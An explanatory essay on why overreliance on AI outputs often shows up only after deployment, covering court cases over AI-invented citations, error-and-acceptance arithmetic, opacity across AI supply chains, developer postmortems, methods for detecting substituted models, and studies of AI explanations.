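# Why failures of reliance on AI often appear only after deployment

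## What a failure of reliance is, and how an AI error becomes a harm

A failure of reliance on AI is a harm or loss caused when someone acts on a wrong AI output or fails to act on a right one. For example, in the California Court of Appeal case *Noland v. Land* (2025), a lawyer filed an opening brief in which AI tools had made up 21 of the 23 quotations from case law. He had not read the cases and told the court he did not know that AI could invent legal authority. He had to pay $10,000.

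The invented quotations did no damage until the lawyer filed them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding agents, now supply text and advice to doctors, lawyers, programmers and people with personal questions. All of these systems sometimes produce fluent but false statements. Developers test for such errors before release, but mostly can't see how people handle them, or who checks the work afterward, until the system is used in real work.

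### Reliance and trust

Reliance here means acting on an AI output or handing a task to the system. Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong or delegating a task the system is unfit for. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring an output that is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, use nearly the same terms and stress that overreliance is a behavior, whatever the person feels. Their example is a programmer who accepts generated code with a security hole, even though the programmer may know enough to act differently.

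Researchers who study automation drew these distinctions long before chatbots. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and automation* (1997), called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of it "disuse". They traced much disuse to false alarms, which are frequent when designers fail to account for how rare the dangerous condition is. Suppose a fault occurs once in 1,000 readings and the alarm sounds wrongly on 1% of the healthy ones. Operators then hear about ten false alarms for every real fault, and some will start to ignore the alarm. Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, "abuse", for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who work with it.

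Trust is an attitude, so a survey that asks people whether they trust AI does not measure what they do with its outputs. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. They adopt a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Reliance is the behaviour at the end of this sequence, so it does not always match trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim and colleagues note, so a hurried lawyer may rely on a tool he partly distrusts.

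Trust still matters because it affects how much people rely on automation. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. In one of their examples, the automated navigation of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In another, operators at some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost part of the benefit.

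### Appropriate reliance

In the simplest account, appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review of about 50 papers for Microsoft, presents this as a two-by-two grid. Accepting a right output is correct reliance on the AI, and rejecting it is underreliance. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting it is correct reliance on oneself.

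The grid grades each decision by its outcome, which can be harsh. Passi and colleagues quote an example from Fok and Weld in which a person is right 60% of the time and the AI 99.999% of the time. A person who is unsure would be sensible to follow the AI, but doing so counts as overreliance on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld distinguish this from grading the strategy, where reliance is appropriate if one could expect the AI to outperform the user on the task. Outcomes are more useful for tracing harms, because a doctor's mistake can harm a patient even if it was reasonable. But overreliance in the outcome sense does not imply that the person was careless.

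The grid also requires a ground truth, meaning a correct answer to check the output against, and outputs that are wholly right or wholly wrong. Often neither condition is met. Most of the cases behind the false quotations in *Noland* were real, so a check that only confirmed that each case existed would have passed most of the brief. For advice about a career or a relationship, there may be no correct answer. Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging such use by whether the person reached their goal, perhaps days or weeks later. This method doesn't require a correct answer, but its results are also affected by everything else that happened to the person in the meantime.

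### Developers, deployers and users

The developer is the organisation that trains or supplies the model. A deployer uses a model in its own work or product, usually without having built it. Hospitals, law firms and shops with a chatbot on their website can be deployers. The user is the person who reads the output and uses it. One person can be both deployer and user, such as a lawyer who chooses a chatbot for his own practice.

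In larger organisations, different people hold the roles, and each has a separate chance to stop an error. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.*, a New York decision, Kevins (2026) imposed sanctions for conduct that began when a lawyer at a firm filed papers citing two cases that do not exist. The firm's handbook had rules on AI, and a supervising lawyer had reviewed her work without noticing anything wrong. Opposing counsel found the errors. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had copied from someone else's brief, but the judge was not convinced, so the part that AI played is in dispute. Whether or not she used AI, the firm, the lawyer, her supervisor and opposing counsel each had a chance to catch the errors, in that order.

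Deployment begins when people can use an AI system's outputs to make real decisions. A hospital that runs a diagnostic system alongside its doctors without showing them the results is still testing it. Once doctors on even one ward use the results to treat patients, the system is deployed, even if the hospital calls it a pilot. After the developer's own tests, a model can be deployed many times, because each firm that builds it into a product or routine brings new users and tasks.

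Policymakers often respond to the risk of error by calling for human oversight. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, point out that this makes users the last line of defence against AI failures. If someone else checks after the user, any account of how harm arises should treat that check as a separate step.

### Four factors between an output and a harm

A short formula keeps the steps apart:

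harms = N × e × a × (1 − c)

N is the number of outputs that a system gives in some period, and e, the error rate, is the share of them that are wrong. The acceptance rate of wrong outputs, a, is the share of them that users act on without correcting. Finally, c is the chance that a later check, such as one by a supervisor, a pharmacist or an automated software test, catches an accepted error in time to prevent the harm. The multiplication narrows all outputs down to the wrong ones, then to the wrong ones that users accept, then to those that no later check catches in time.

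Whether a check catches an error "in time" depends on which harm one is counting. In *Noland*, opposing counsel never alerted the judges to the false quotations, and the court found them itself. That check kept invented law out of the judgment, but only after the court had spent what it called excessive time trying to track down the authorities.

Take two invented systems, each of which gives 1,000 outputs to users whose work nobody checks afterwards, so that c = 0.

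| System | Outputs (N) | Error rate (e) | Wrong outputs | Acceptance rate of wrong outputs (a) | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| B | 1,000 | 4% | 40 | 70% | 28 |

System B makes fewer than half as many errors as A but does more harm. An accuracy test would rank B first, and that ranking would be correct for e. Without a further check, B would do less harm than A only if its users accepted fewer than half of its wrong outputs. If users' behavior stayed the same, the deployer could add a later check. Catching two in every seven accepted errors would reduce B's harm to 20, the same as A's.

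Whether acceptance rises as errors become rarer is an empirical question. Ibrahim and colleagues expect something like this: as systems improve, their outputs look more convincing, and people find the remaining errors harder to detect. They offer this as an argument for measuring overreliance, but do not measure e and a together in one system. If they are right, the increase in a offsets part of each gain in accuracy. The gain disappears only when a rises by a larger factor than e falls, as in the example, where a rises by a factor of 3.5 and e falls by a factor of 2.5.

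The factors also have to describe the same outputs. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of 1,000 questions are routine and half are hard. The AI gets 2% of the routine questions wrong, and users accept 20% of those errors. It gets 10% of the hard questions wrong, and users accept 80% of those errors. Users therefore accept 2 errors on the routine questions and 40 on the hard ones, 42 in all. Multiplying the average error rate (6%) by the plain average of the acceptance rates (50%) would predict 30. An acceptance rate from a laboratory study with easy, planted errors can therefore mislead when combined with an error rate from another source.

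Many experiments that measure reliance count a user as relying on the AI whenever the final answer agrees with it, even if the user would have given the same wrong answer alone. Ibrahim and colleagues describe an alternative called the switch fraction, which is how often people drop their first answer and adopt the AI's. This comes closer to measuring the harm that the AI added. But it requires a first answer made without the AI, and someone who asks a chatbot to draft a contract usually hasn't drafted one beforehand.

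### What the formula omits

The formula counts every uncaught error as one harm, whether it is a misspelt name or a wrong drug dose. If A's 20 accepted errors were wrong doses and B's 28 were misspelt names, B would be preferable despite having more errors. A fuller calculation would weight each error by its severity. Severity may also affect a and c, since people may check more carefully when they know the stakes are high.

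An error rate is also an average, so it doesn't show how errors cluster. At a 4% error rate, 1,000 outputs contain 40 errors on average. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually fall between about 28 and 52. If they all come from a single fault that has a 4% chance of being present, the average is still 40, but there is a 96% chance of no errors and a 4% chance of 1,000. Ibrahim and colleagues raise this problem for infrastructure, healthcare and public safety, where several organisations may buy the same system and share its weaknesses.

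Clustering can also defeat later checks. Three checkers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss under 3% if they failed independently, but still 30% if they all missed the same errors. Mixon reports in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction* that the lawyer in *Noland* used ChatGPT to enhance the brief and then checked it with three other companies' chatbots, Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained. One case doesn't show how often AI checkers fail together, but a deployer who assumes that they fail independently may set c far too high.

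The formula leaves out underreliance, a failure of reliance in which harm comes from ignoring a right output. The number of right outputs that users reject is N × (1 − e) multiplied by the share of right outputs they reject. System A gives 900 right outputs. If the wariness that keeps its users from accepting most of its errors also leads them to reject 10% of the right outputs, they lose 90 correct answers. The formula also leaves out the benefit of the right outputs that users accept. A deployer choosing between A and B would need all of these quantities, not just the number of accepted errors.

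### Counting incidents

The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI systems of all kinds, from chatbots to driver assistance. Ibrahim and colleagues gave the titles and descriptions of 1,339 of its incidents to three language models (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) with the same instructions. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models did, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%. The yearly number of overreliance incidents rose as AI came into wider use, and they describe overreliance as a sustained share of reported incidents over the past decade.

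The labels are rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents by hand, without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.53. According to the paper, the models had labelled half of this sample as overreliance, but its results table gives the share as 37%, and the table's other figures fit only 37%.

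If the table is right, the hand labels contradict 11 of the models' 37 positive labels and 11 of their 63 negative ones. The models labelled most of the database negative, so applying the same proportions to all 1,339 incidents would give about 300 cases of overreliance, roughly twice the published count. That estimate is shaky because it depends on one person's judgement and an unclear sample. Ibrahim and colleagues claim only that the labels can be used to describe trends.

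The 11% is a share of reported incidents, not the rate at which people overrely on AI, and even perfect labels would not change that. Calculating the rate would require the number of wrong outputs that people received, which the database does not include. The share can also change when people's use of AI does not. For example, a surge in reports of deepfake fraud, which the labelling instructions excluded from overreliance, would lower it. The database also omits incidents that no one notices or reports.

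The rising yearly count is just as hard to interpret. If use of system A grew from 1,000 outputs to 10,000, its accepted errors would grow from 20 to 200 even if e, a and c did not change. The count could rise even while each output became safer to use, if use grew faster than safety improved. Telling these possibilities apart requires records of how many outputs people received, how many were wrong, and what people then did.

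## What users and deploying organisations cannot see

A chatbot's error rate can change while everything its users see stays the same. The developer can move requests to different servers or rewrite the model's instructions without changing the name on the screen. A system is opaque when the people affected by it cannot find out how it produces its outputs. Opacity keeps people from knowing when to check answers more carefully, though it doesn't make the answers wrong. If a tool's error rate doubles after users have learned over some months that it is usually right, they will probably keep accepting its answers as often as before until they run into enough mistakes to notice the change.

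### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), identified three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, when companies and public bodies withhold how a system works to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it, as spammers would if they knew the rules of a spam filter. The second is lack of technical knowledge, since reading and writing code is a specialist skill. The third is the way learned models work. A program that learns to recognise handwritten digits adjusts thousands of numbers until its answers are mostly right, and those numbers need not match the strokes and loops that a person would use to describe a digit.

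Each source needs a different remedy, such as disclosure for secrecy and education for lack of knowledge. The lawyer in *Noland* told the court he did not know that AI could invent legal authority, a fact anyone could have looked up. Neither disclosure nor education does much about the nature of learned models, which limits what anyone can see, including the developer's own engineers.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave a more general definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements that matter for judging its result. It is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person ever to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which take far more steps than anyone can follow.

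His definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time, so the same system can be more opaque to a hospital than to its supplier. It also counts a system as opaque to anyone who doesn't know all of its relevant elements. Almost nobody knows all the relevant elements of a car or a medicine, so opacity in this sense cannot by itself distinguish dangerous ignorance from harmless ignorance. Making that distinction requires looking at which elements a person doesn't know.

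### What goes into one answer

Suppose a customer asks a clothing shop's chatbot whether she can return a coat after 40 days, and the chatbot wrongly says yes. The shop is the deployer. It rents the chatbot's model from a developer through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The mistake could have entered at any of several layers.

The training data is the text the model learned from. The developer knows where it came from, although nobody could read all of it. Outsiders know what the developer publishes, which is often little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. Eight disclosed nothing on the five questions about the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages.

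Training produces the weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Five of the 13 developers release their models' weights openly. A shop that runs an open model on its own machines can be sure that nobody has changed the weights since last week, but it can't tell from them why the model said yes about the coat.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the software places before the user's message. The shop writes the one for its chatbot, and developers write those for their own apps, but customers rarely see either. A developer can earn the Index's point for disclosing system prompts by publishing the default prompt for just one of its distribution channels, and can keep its other prompts private.

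Many products also search a collection of documents and paste the relevant passages into the request. If the shop's collection still holds last year's policy, which allowed 60 days, the model may summarise it accurately and still give a wrong answer. The shop could discover this in a minute, but the developer has no way to know that the policy changed. The software also adds earlier messages from the conversation to the request, so the answer depends on which ones it keeps.

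Routing determines which server, and sometimes which model, handles the request. The host may run a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and money. Some deployers buy access through a relay, a company that resells many developers' models through one connection. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, note that a relay can rewrite the prompt, add documents or send the request to a cheaper model without the client directly observing any of this.

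Reasoning effort is how much intermediate text the model writes before it answers. More effort usually gives better answers but takes longer. Deployers can often set it, and some products let users choose it from a menu or show them part of the reasoning. Most people use the product's default.

The model then computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software samples one at random, usually after excluding the least likely. The same question can therefore get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next, even though nobody has changed anything. Finally, filters may block or alter the prompt or the answer. The organisation that runs a filter knows its rules, but others see only a refusal, an odd gap or nothing unusual.

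| Layer | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Knows the sources | Sees what the developer publishes | Sees what the developer publishes |
| Weights | Holds them but can't read reasons from them | Holds them only if the model is open | Could obtain them only if the model is open |
| System prompt | Writes it for its own apps | Writes it for its own product | Rarely sees it |
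| Documents and earlier messages | Receives the text but rarely reads it | Can inspect the documents | Sees own messages, and sources if the product shows them |
| Routing and quantisation | Knows, if it runs the servers | Rarely learns of it | Rarely learns of it |
| Reasoning effort | Sets the default | Can often change it | Sometimes has a menu |
| Sampling | Controls the method | Can often adjust some settings | Sees only the result |
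| Filters | Knows its own | Knows its own | Sees the effect at most |

This is the usual arrangement, but products differ. A deployer that runs an open model on its own servers belongs in the developer's column for most rows. A person who uses the developer's own app has no separate deployer, so they can ask only the developer.

### How supply chains divide knowledge

Several companies often stand between the people who train a model and the person who reads its answer. A developer may supply a model to a cloud host, which sells access to a software firm, which builds a note-taking tool that a hospital buys. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for how far along such a chain each firm can see. The hospital can ask the software firm which model it uses, but the hospital has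 no contract with the developer and may never learn that the developer or the host has changed something.

Developers have an equally limited view of how their systems are used. They can count requests, but a request to summarise a conversation looks much the same whether a doctor or a student will read the summary. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects complaints of this kind for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It draws on workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and with staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers.

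One participant said that organisations cannot see what outside applications do with their data. Some of the reviewed papers describe legal barriers to sharing information: activity logs may contain personal data, and developers may be bound by privacy commitments to business customers. Participants also mentioned employees who use AI through personal accounts, so their employer may not know they rely on it. The workshops show which gaps practitioners worry about but don't measure how common each gap is.

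The formula harms = N × e × a × (1 − c) is hard to fill in because the developer and the deployer each see different parts of it. The developer knows how many outputs it supplies (N) and can measure an error rate on its own test questions. The deployer is better placed to see what its staff accept (a) and what later checks catch (c). The error rate in real use (e) depends on both the developer and the deployer. For example, a shop's outdated return policy can raise e even when the model is not at fault.

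The Transparency Index roughly measures how much developers tell everyone else. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Developers averaged 69% on questions about release, such as terms of use and change logs, but 38% on basic facts about the model and 25% on usage data. All 13 developers publish a change log, but six disclose no versioning protocol, so a deployer may not be able to tell which version of a model it is using.

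The average had been 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues describe the drop as a deterioration. Some of the drop does reflect less disclosure. AI21 Labs, for instance, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. However, only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same between the two editions, several became stricter, and the set of companies changed, so the two averages don't show how much of the drop comes from developers disclosing less.

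A developer can also score highly for disclosure on the Index while knowing rather little about how people use its models, because it can earn points by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the party that holds it. IBM and Writer scored 80% and 100% on usage data, but both state that they lack information from deployers about how intensively and for what purposes people use their models.

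### Three faults in August and September 2025

The clearest examples of how this looks from the outside are two accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published after its users complained. One, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), describes faults in the systems that serve the models. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of chip, sold it through its own API, Amazon's Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and aimed for the same quality everywhere.

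On 5 August, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, which were configured for an upcoming version that could take in one million tokens of text at once. At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load, which sent more short requests to those servers. The share of affected requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

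About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Once a server had handled a request, it tended to get the follow-up messages, so some users had a bad conversation from beginning to end while others noticed nothing. The misrouted share also varied with where people had bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

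On 25 August Anthropic introduced a separate error on one of its three chip types. A change meant to speed up the software sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Users who asked a question in English might find Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and programmers might get code with obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on 2 September.

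The remaining fault went back to December 2024, when engineers found that the software on these chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the sampling code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. The workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server handles together). The same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next, and the fault could appear or disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed the fault in its Haiku 3.5 model and suspected it in Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as well.

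Users began reporting worse answers in early August. Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, because the first reports looked like the ordinary variation in user feedback. By then three overlapping faults were causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and the reports contradicted each other. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which looked routine.

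Individual users cannot reliably tell from their own results whether a tool's error rate has doubled. Suppose a tool gets 4% of questions wrong and the rate then rises to 8%. Someone who asks 50 questions should expect two errors before the change and four after it. But about 14% of such users would see four or more errors with no change at all, and about 23% would see two or fewer after the doubling. These figures assume that users recognise every error. In practice they miss some, which makes the change harder to detect. Telling the two rates apart reliably requires pooling many users' results, and usually only the developer can do that.

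Anthropic had pooled data, but its tests still missed the faults. Before releasing a change widely, it normally ran benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model by hand, and released the change to a small group. According to Anthropic, the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A coding agent that writes a faulty line and then repairs it will still pass a test that grades the final program. Anthropic's privacy controls also limited when engineers could look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not read the ones that had gone wrong.

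Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous quality checks on the systems that serve real users. It also said that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, but customers cannot verify this. The postmortem gives the share of requests that were misrouted but not the share of answers that were wrong as a result, so it doesn't show how far e rose.

### Three changes in March and April 2026

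Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a second wave of complaints to three product changes, not to faults in the chips or servers. Customers who called the same models directly through the API did not get these changes, so two firms could use the same model in the same week and get work of different quality.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code from high to medium. For some users, the model had been thinking for so long that the program seemed frozen, and internal tests suggested that medium effort was much faster and only slightly worse on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added startup notices and a control for choosing the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April the company restored the higher default.

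Users could see this change and undo it if they disliked it. Most left the setting alone, which suggests that disclosure does little when it is just one more dialog box. However, the account does not rule out that many of them were content with faster answers.

On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change meant to save money and time. When a user came back to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning at every later turn of that session. The model continued to edit files and run commands, but it kept losing the record of why it had chosen its earlier steps. Users reported that the assistant was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Some also reached their usage limits sooner. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because each request had to process text that the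 system would normally have stored.

The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product daily. It appeared only in sessions that had sat idle, which tests seldom reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to detect. One ran only on Anthropic's internal version, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

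Finally, on 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that asked for at most 25 words between actions and at most 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they deleted the word limits on 20 April.

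As in 2025, Anthropic found early complaints hard to tell from normal variation. Each change reached a different group of users on a different schedule, so the combined effect looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither internal use nor the evaluations reproduced the problems. Specific, repeatable examples from users eventually allowed engineers to find the causes. OpenAI also acted on user reports when it withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025.

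Both accounts come from the company at fault, which chose what to include. They are good evidence that an error rate can rise for weeks without customers being able to confirm it. However, they describe degraded answers rather than the losses that may have followed, and they do not count failures of reliance. How often other developers have similar trouble is unknown, because publishing such detail is voluntary. Anthropic said in 2025 that it does not usually share this much.

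### Testing a model from the outside

A customer who suspects that the model has changed could try to check by sending test questions through the API. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well this works when a provider secretly replaces the advertised model. The provider's motive is to save money, since a smaller or quantised model is cheaper to run. A provider may also divert requests to another model when the advertised one is busy.

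The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but this is unreliable. The models in the study usually gave their family and developer but failed to report their size or whether they were quantised. A system prompt telling them to claim another identity sharply reduced the test's accuracy. Cai and colleagues next trained classifiers to recognise a model by its style, using 10,000 sample texts from each version. Earlier research had used this method to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy, but accuracy stayed around 50%, no better than chance, when the classifiers had to tell a model from its own quantised copy.

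A more careful method compares two sets of answers, one from the suspect service and one from a copy known to be genuine. It counts how many tokens two answers share in the same positions and combines the averages:

difference = (similarity within set 1) + (similarity within set 2) − 2 × (similarity between the sets)

If both services run the same model, answers from different services are about as similar as answers from the same service, so the measured difference is near zero. To judge whether a larger difference could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and recalculates the difference each time.

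Cai and colleagues set this test to raise a false alarm 5% of the time. It rarely detected a quantised copy of a smaller model, even when the provider used the copy for every request. It did better on larger models until the provider mixed genuine and substituted answers. With 20% of answers substituted, it raised the alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than for an honest provider. Honest providers can also fail such a test, because their software differs in small ways. Answers from commercial services to 100 questions never exactly matched those from a local copy of the same model, even with random sampling switched off.

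Benchmark scores were no more helpful. A quantised version of Llama 3 70B scored 77.84% on a broad knowledge test, against 78.17% for the original, and did slightly better than the original on a set of difficult science questions. For many purposes the customer may lose little, but the loss depends on the model and the task. A smaller version of Llama 3 fell from about 20% to 15% on mathematics problems after quantisation. An average score on public questions is also weak evidence of how well a model handles, for example, drug names in a particular hospital's notes.

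Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text because they respond to small changes in the weights. But the customer needs a copy of the genuine weights for comparison, which rules out most commercial models. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues compared, including Anthropic, returned no probabilities. A more robust solution is secure hardware that certifies which model it is running. In Cai and colleagues' trial, this hardware reduced total throughput by less than 3% under a heavy load, but the provider has to install it and offer the certificate.

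Newer work has had more success detecting crude substitutions. Miao and colleagues repeatedly ask a model to pick a random item, such as a number or colour, from a short list. Models differ in how often they pick each option, so the pattern works as a fingerprint. With 250 requests spread over five such questions, at an estimated cost of less than five US cents, the test detected most cases in which one of 16 models fully replaced another. It requires a trusted source of the genuine model. For some models, minor changes in settings also trigger it, and it cannot distinguish a substituted model from the genuine one with an added document or a hidden prompt.

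Large model substitutions seem to happen at least among unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the developers do not sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers and tested three of them. Of 24 model connections, 11 failed a fingerprint check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed check as evidence, not proof, of substitution, and don't extend their results to the other 14 services. A hospital that buys from an official channel faces a different and probably smaller risk.

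These tests would probably have missed most of the faults that Anthropic described, which they were not built to detect. At a misrouting rate of 0.8%, a batch of 250 test requests would include two misrouted ones on average, and even those would have gone to a version of the right model. The bug that erased earlier reasoning appeared only in Claude Code sessions resumed after an hour, so a series of one-line questions would not have triggered it. If the developer changes its own service, the customer also loses the trusted reference. A fingerprint saved from an earlier month could show that something had changed, but not whether the answers had got worse.

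### Is it reasonable to rely on what one cannot inspect?

People take medicines, fly in aircraft and follow specialists' advice without understanding how any of these work. Alex John London made this point about AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they have long prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder without a settled explanation of why it helps. They have also relied on plausible theories of mechanism to adopt treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London concludes that a hospital should prefer an accurate system that nobody can explain to a less accurate one that people can explain, provided that careful testing has established the accuracy.

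Juan Durán and Nico Formanek reached a similar view about computer simulations in *Grounds for Trust* (2018). They accept that simulations are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, but argue that a scientist can still be justified in believing the results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They name four kinds of evidence for reliability: checks that the program does what its designers intended and matches the world, tests of whether results hold up when assumptions vary, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

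This is a strong argument against requiring every user to understand the weights. A printout of billions of numbers would be useless to the customer with the coat, but a record showing that the chatbot answers 99% of return questions correctly would be very useful. However, the argument only justifies reliance where such a record exists and still applies. Aspirin sold today contains the same active ingredient as the tablets used in the trials, whereas the service called "Sonnet 4" changed in several ways during August 2025 while keeping its name. London himself would confine AI systems to the specific tasks for which someone has validated them, but people ask a general chatbot whatever question they have.

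An AI tool's long-run error rate can be accurate without showing staff when they need to check its outputs more carefully. A defender of the reliability view can argue that a product need not be perfectly stable, since human specialists have bad days too and their long-run record already includes them. The same could hold for AI if someone counted errors over a long enough period. But an average can hide bad weeks from the people using the tool. For example, a hypothetical tool with an error rate of 4% in 50 weeks of the year and 12% in the other two has a yearly average of 4.3%, barely above its normal rate. If staff receive 1,000 outputs a week and accept half of the wrong ones, they let through 20 errors in a normal week and 60 in a bad one.

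Some deployers can get much closer to the aspirin case. A hospital can buy a fixed version of a diagnostic system and test it on its own patients. A firm can run an open model on its own machines and repeat the same test questions every week. Reliance can be reasonable in both cases, even though the weights remain unreadable. Deployers who rent a model have less control. They can often request a particular version by name and test it on questions with known answers, which guards against an announced upgrade or a large drop in quality. A fixed version name would not have protected them in August 2025, because the faults were in the servers and sampling code that ran the model.

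## Whether explanations, displayed reasoning and sources help users catch errors

Most people who use an AI tool don't have a measured error rate for it and can't inspect the model. They have the answer and whatever the product displays with it, such as a justification, the model's intermediate reasoning, links to sources or a confidence score. Designers add these features partly to help people notice wrong answers. In experiments, some of the features have led people to accept fewer wrong answers, and others have led them to accept more.

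### What an aid has to do

An aid helps if it makes users accept fewer wrong outputs without making them reject right ones just as readily. In this hypothetical example, a tool gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a firm tests three additions to the screen. The last column shows the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones.

| Addition | Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | Right answers accepted (of 900) | Difference |
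|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 (60%) | 855 (95%) | 35 points |
| A general warning | 40 (40%) | 675 (75%) | 35 points |
| A fluent justification | 75 (75%) | 891 (99%) | 24 points |
| A link to the passage that settles the question | 30 (30%) | 846 (94%) | 64 points |

The warning cuts accepted errors by a third, but only because it makes users more suspicious of every answer. They accept 20 fewer errors but reject 180 more right answers. That is worthwhile only if accepting an error does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, which may be true for drug doses but probably isn't for restaurant tips. The warning would still look like a success in a study that counted only accepted errors. The link is the only addition that helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

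### Explanations of a classifier's advice

Many early studies reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have scored higher alone than they did with its help. Anything that persuaded people to agree with it would therefore have raised their scores.

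Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. They recruited 1,626 online workers, who either judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the law school questions. Every assisted group saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law school questions.

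On beer reviews, people working alone scored 82%. They scored 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its choice. Explanations made no statistically significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and law school questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A person wrote the explanations for the law school questions, including those for wrong answers, so the problem was not limited to poor machine-generated explanations.

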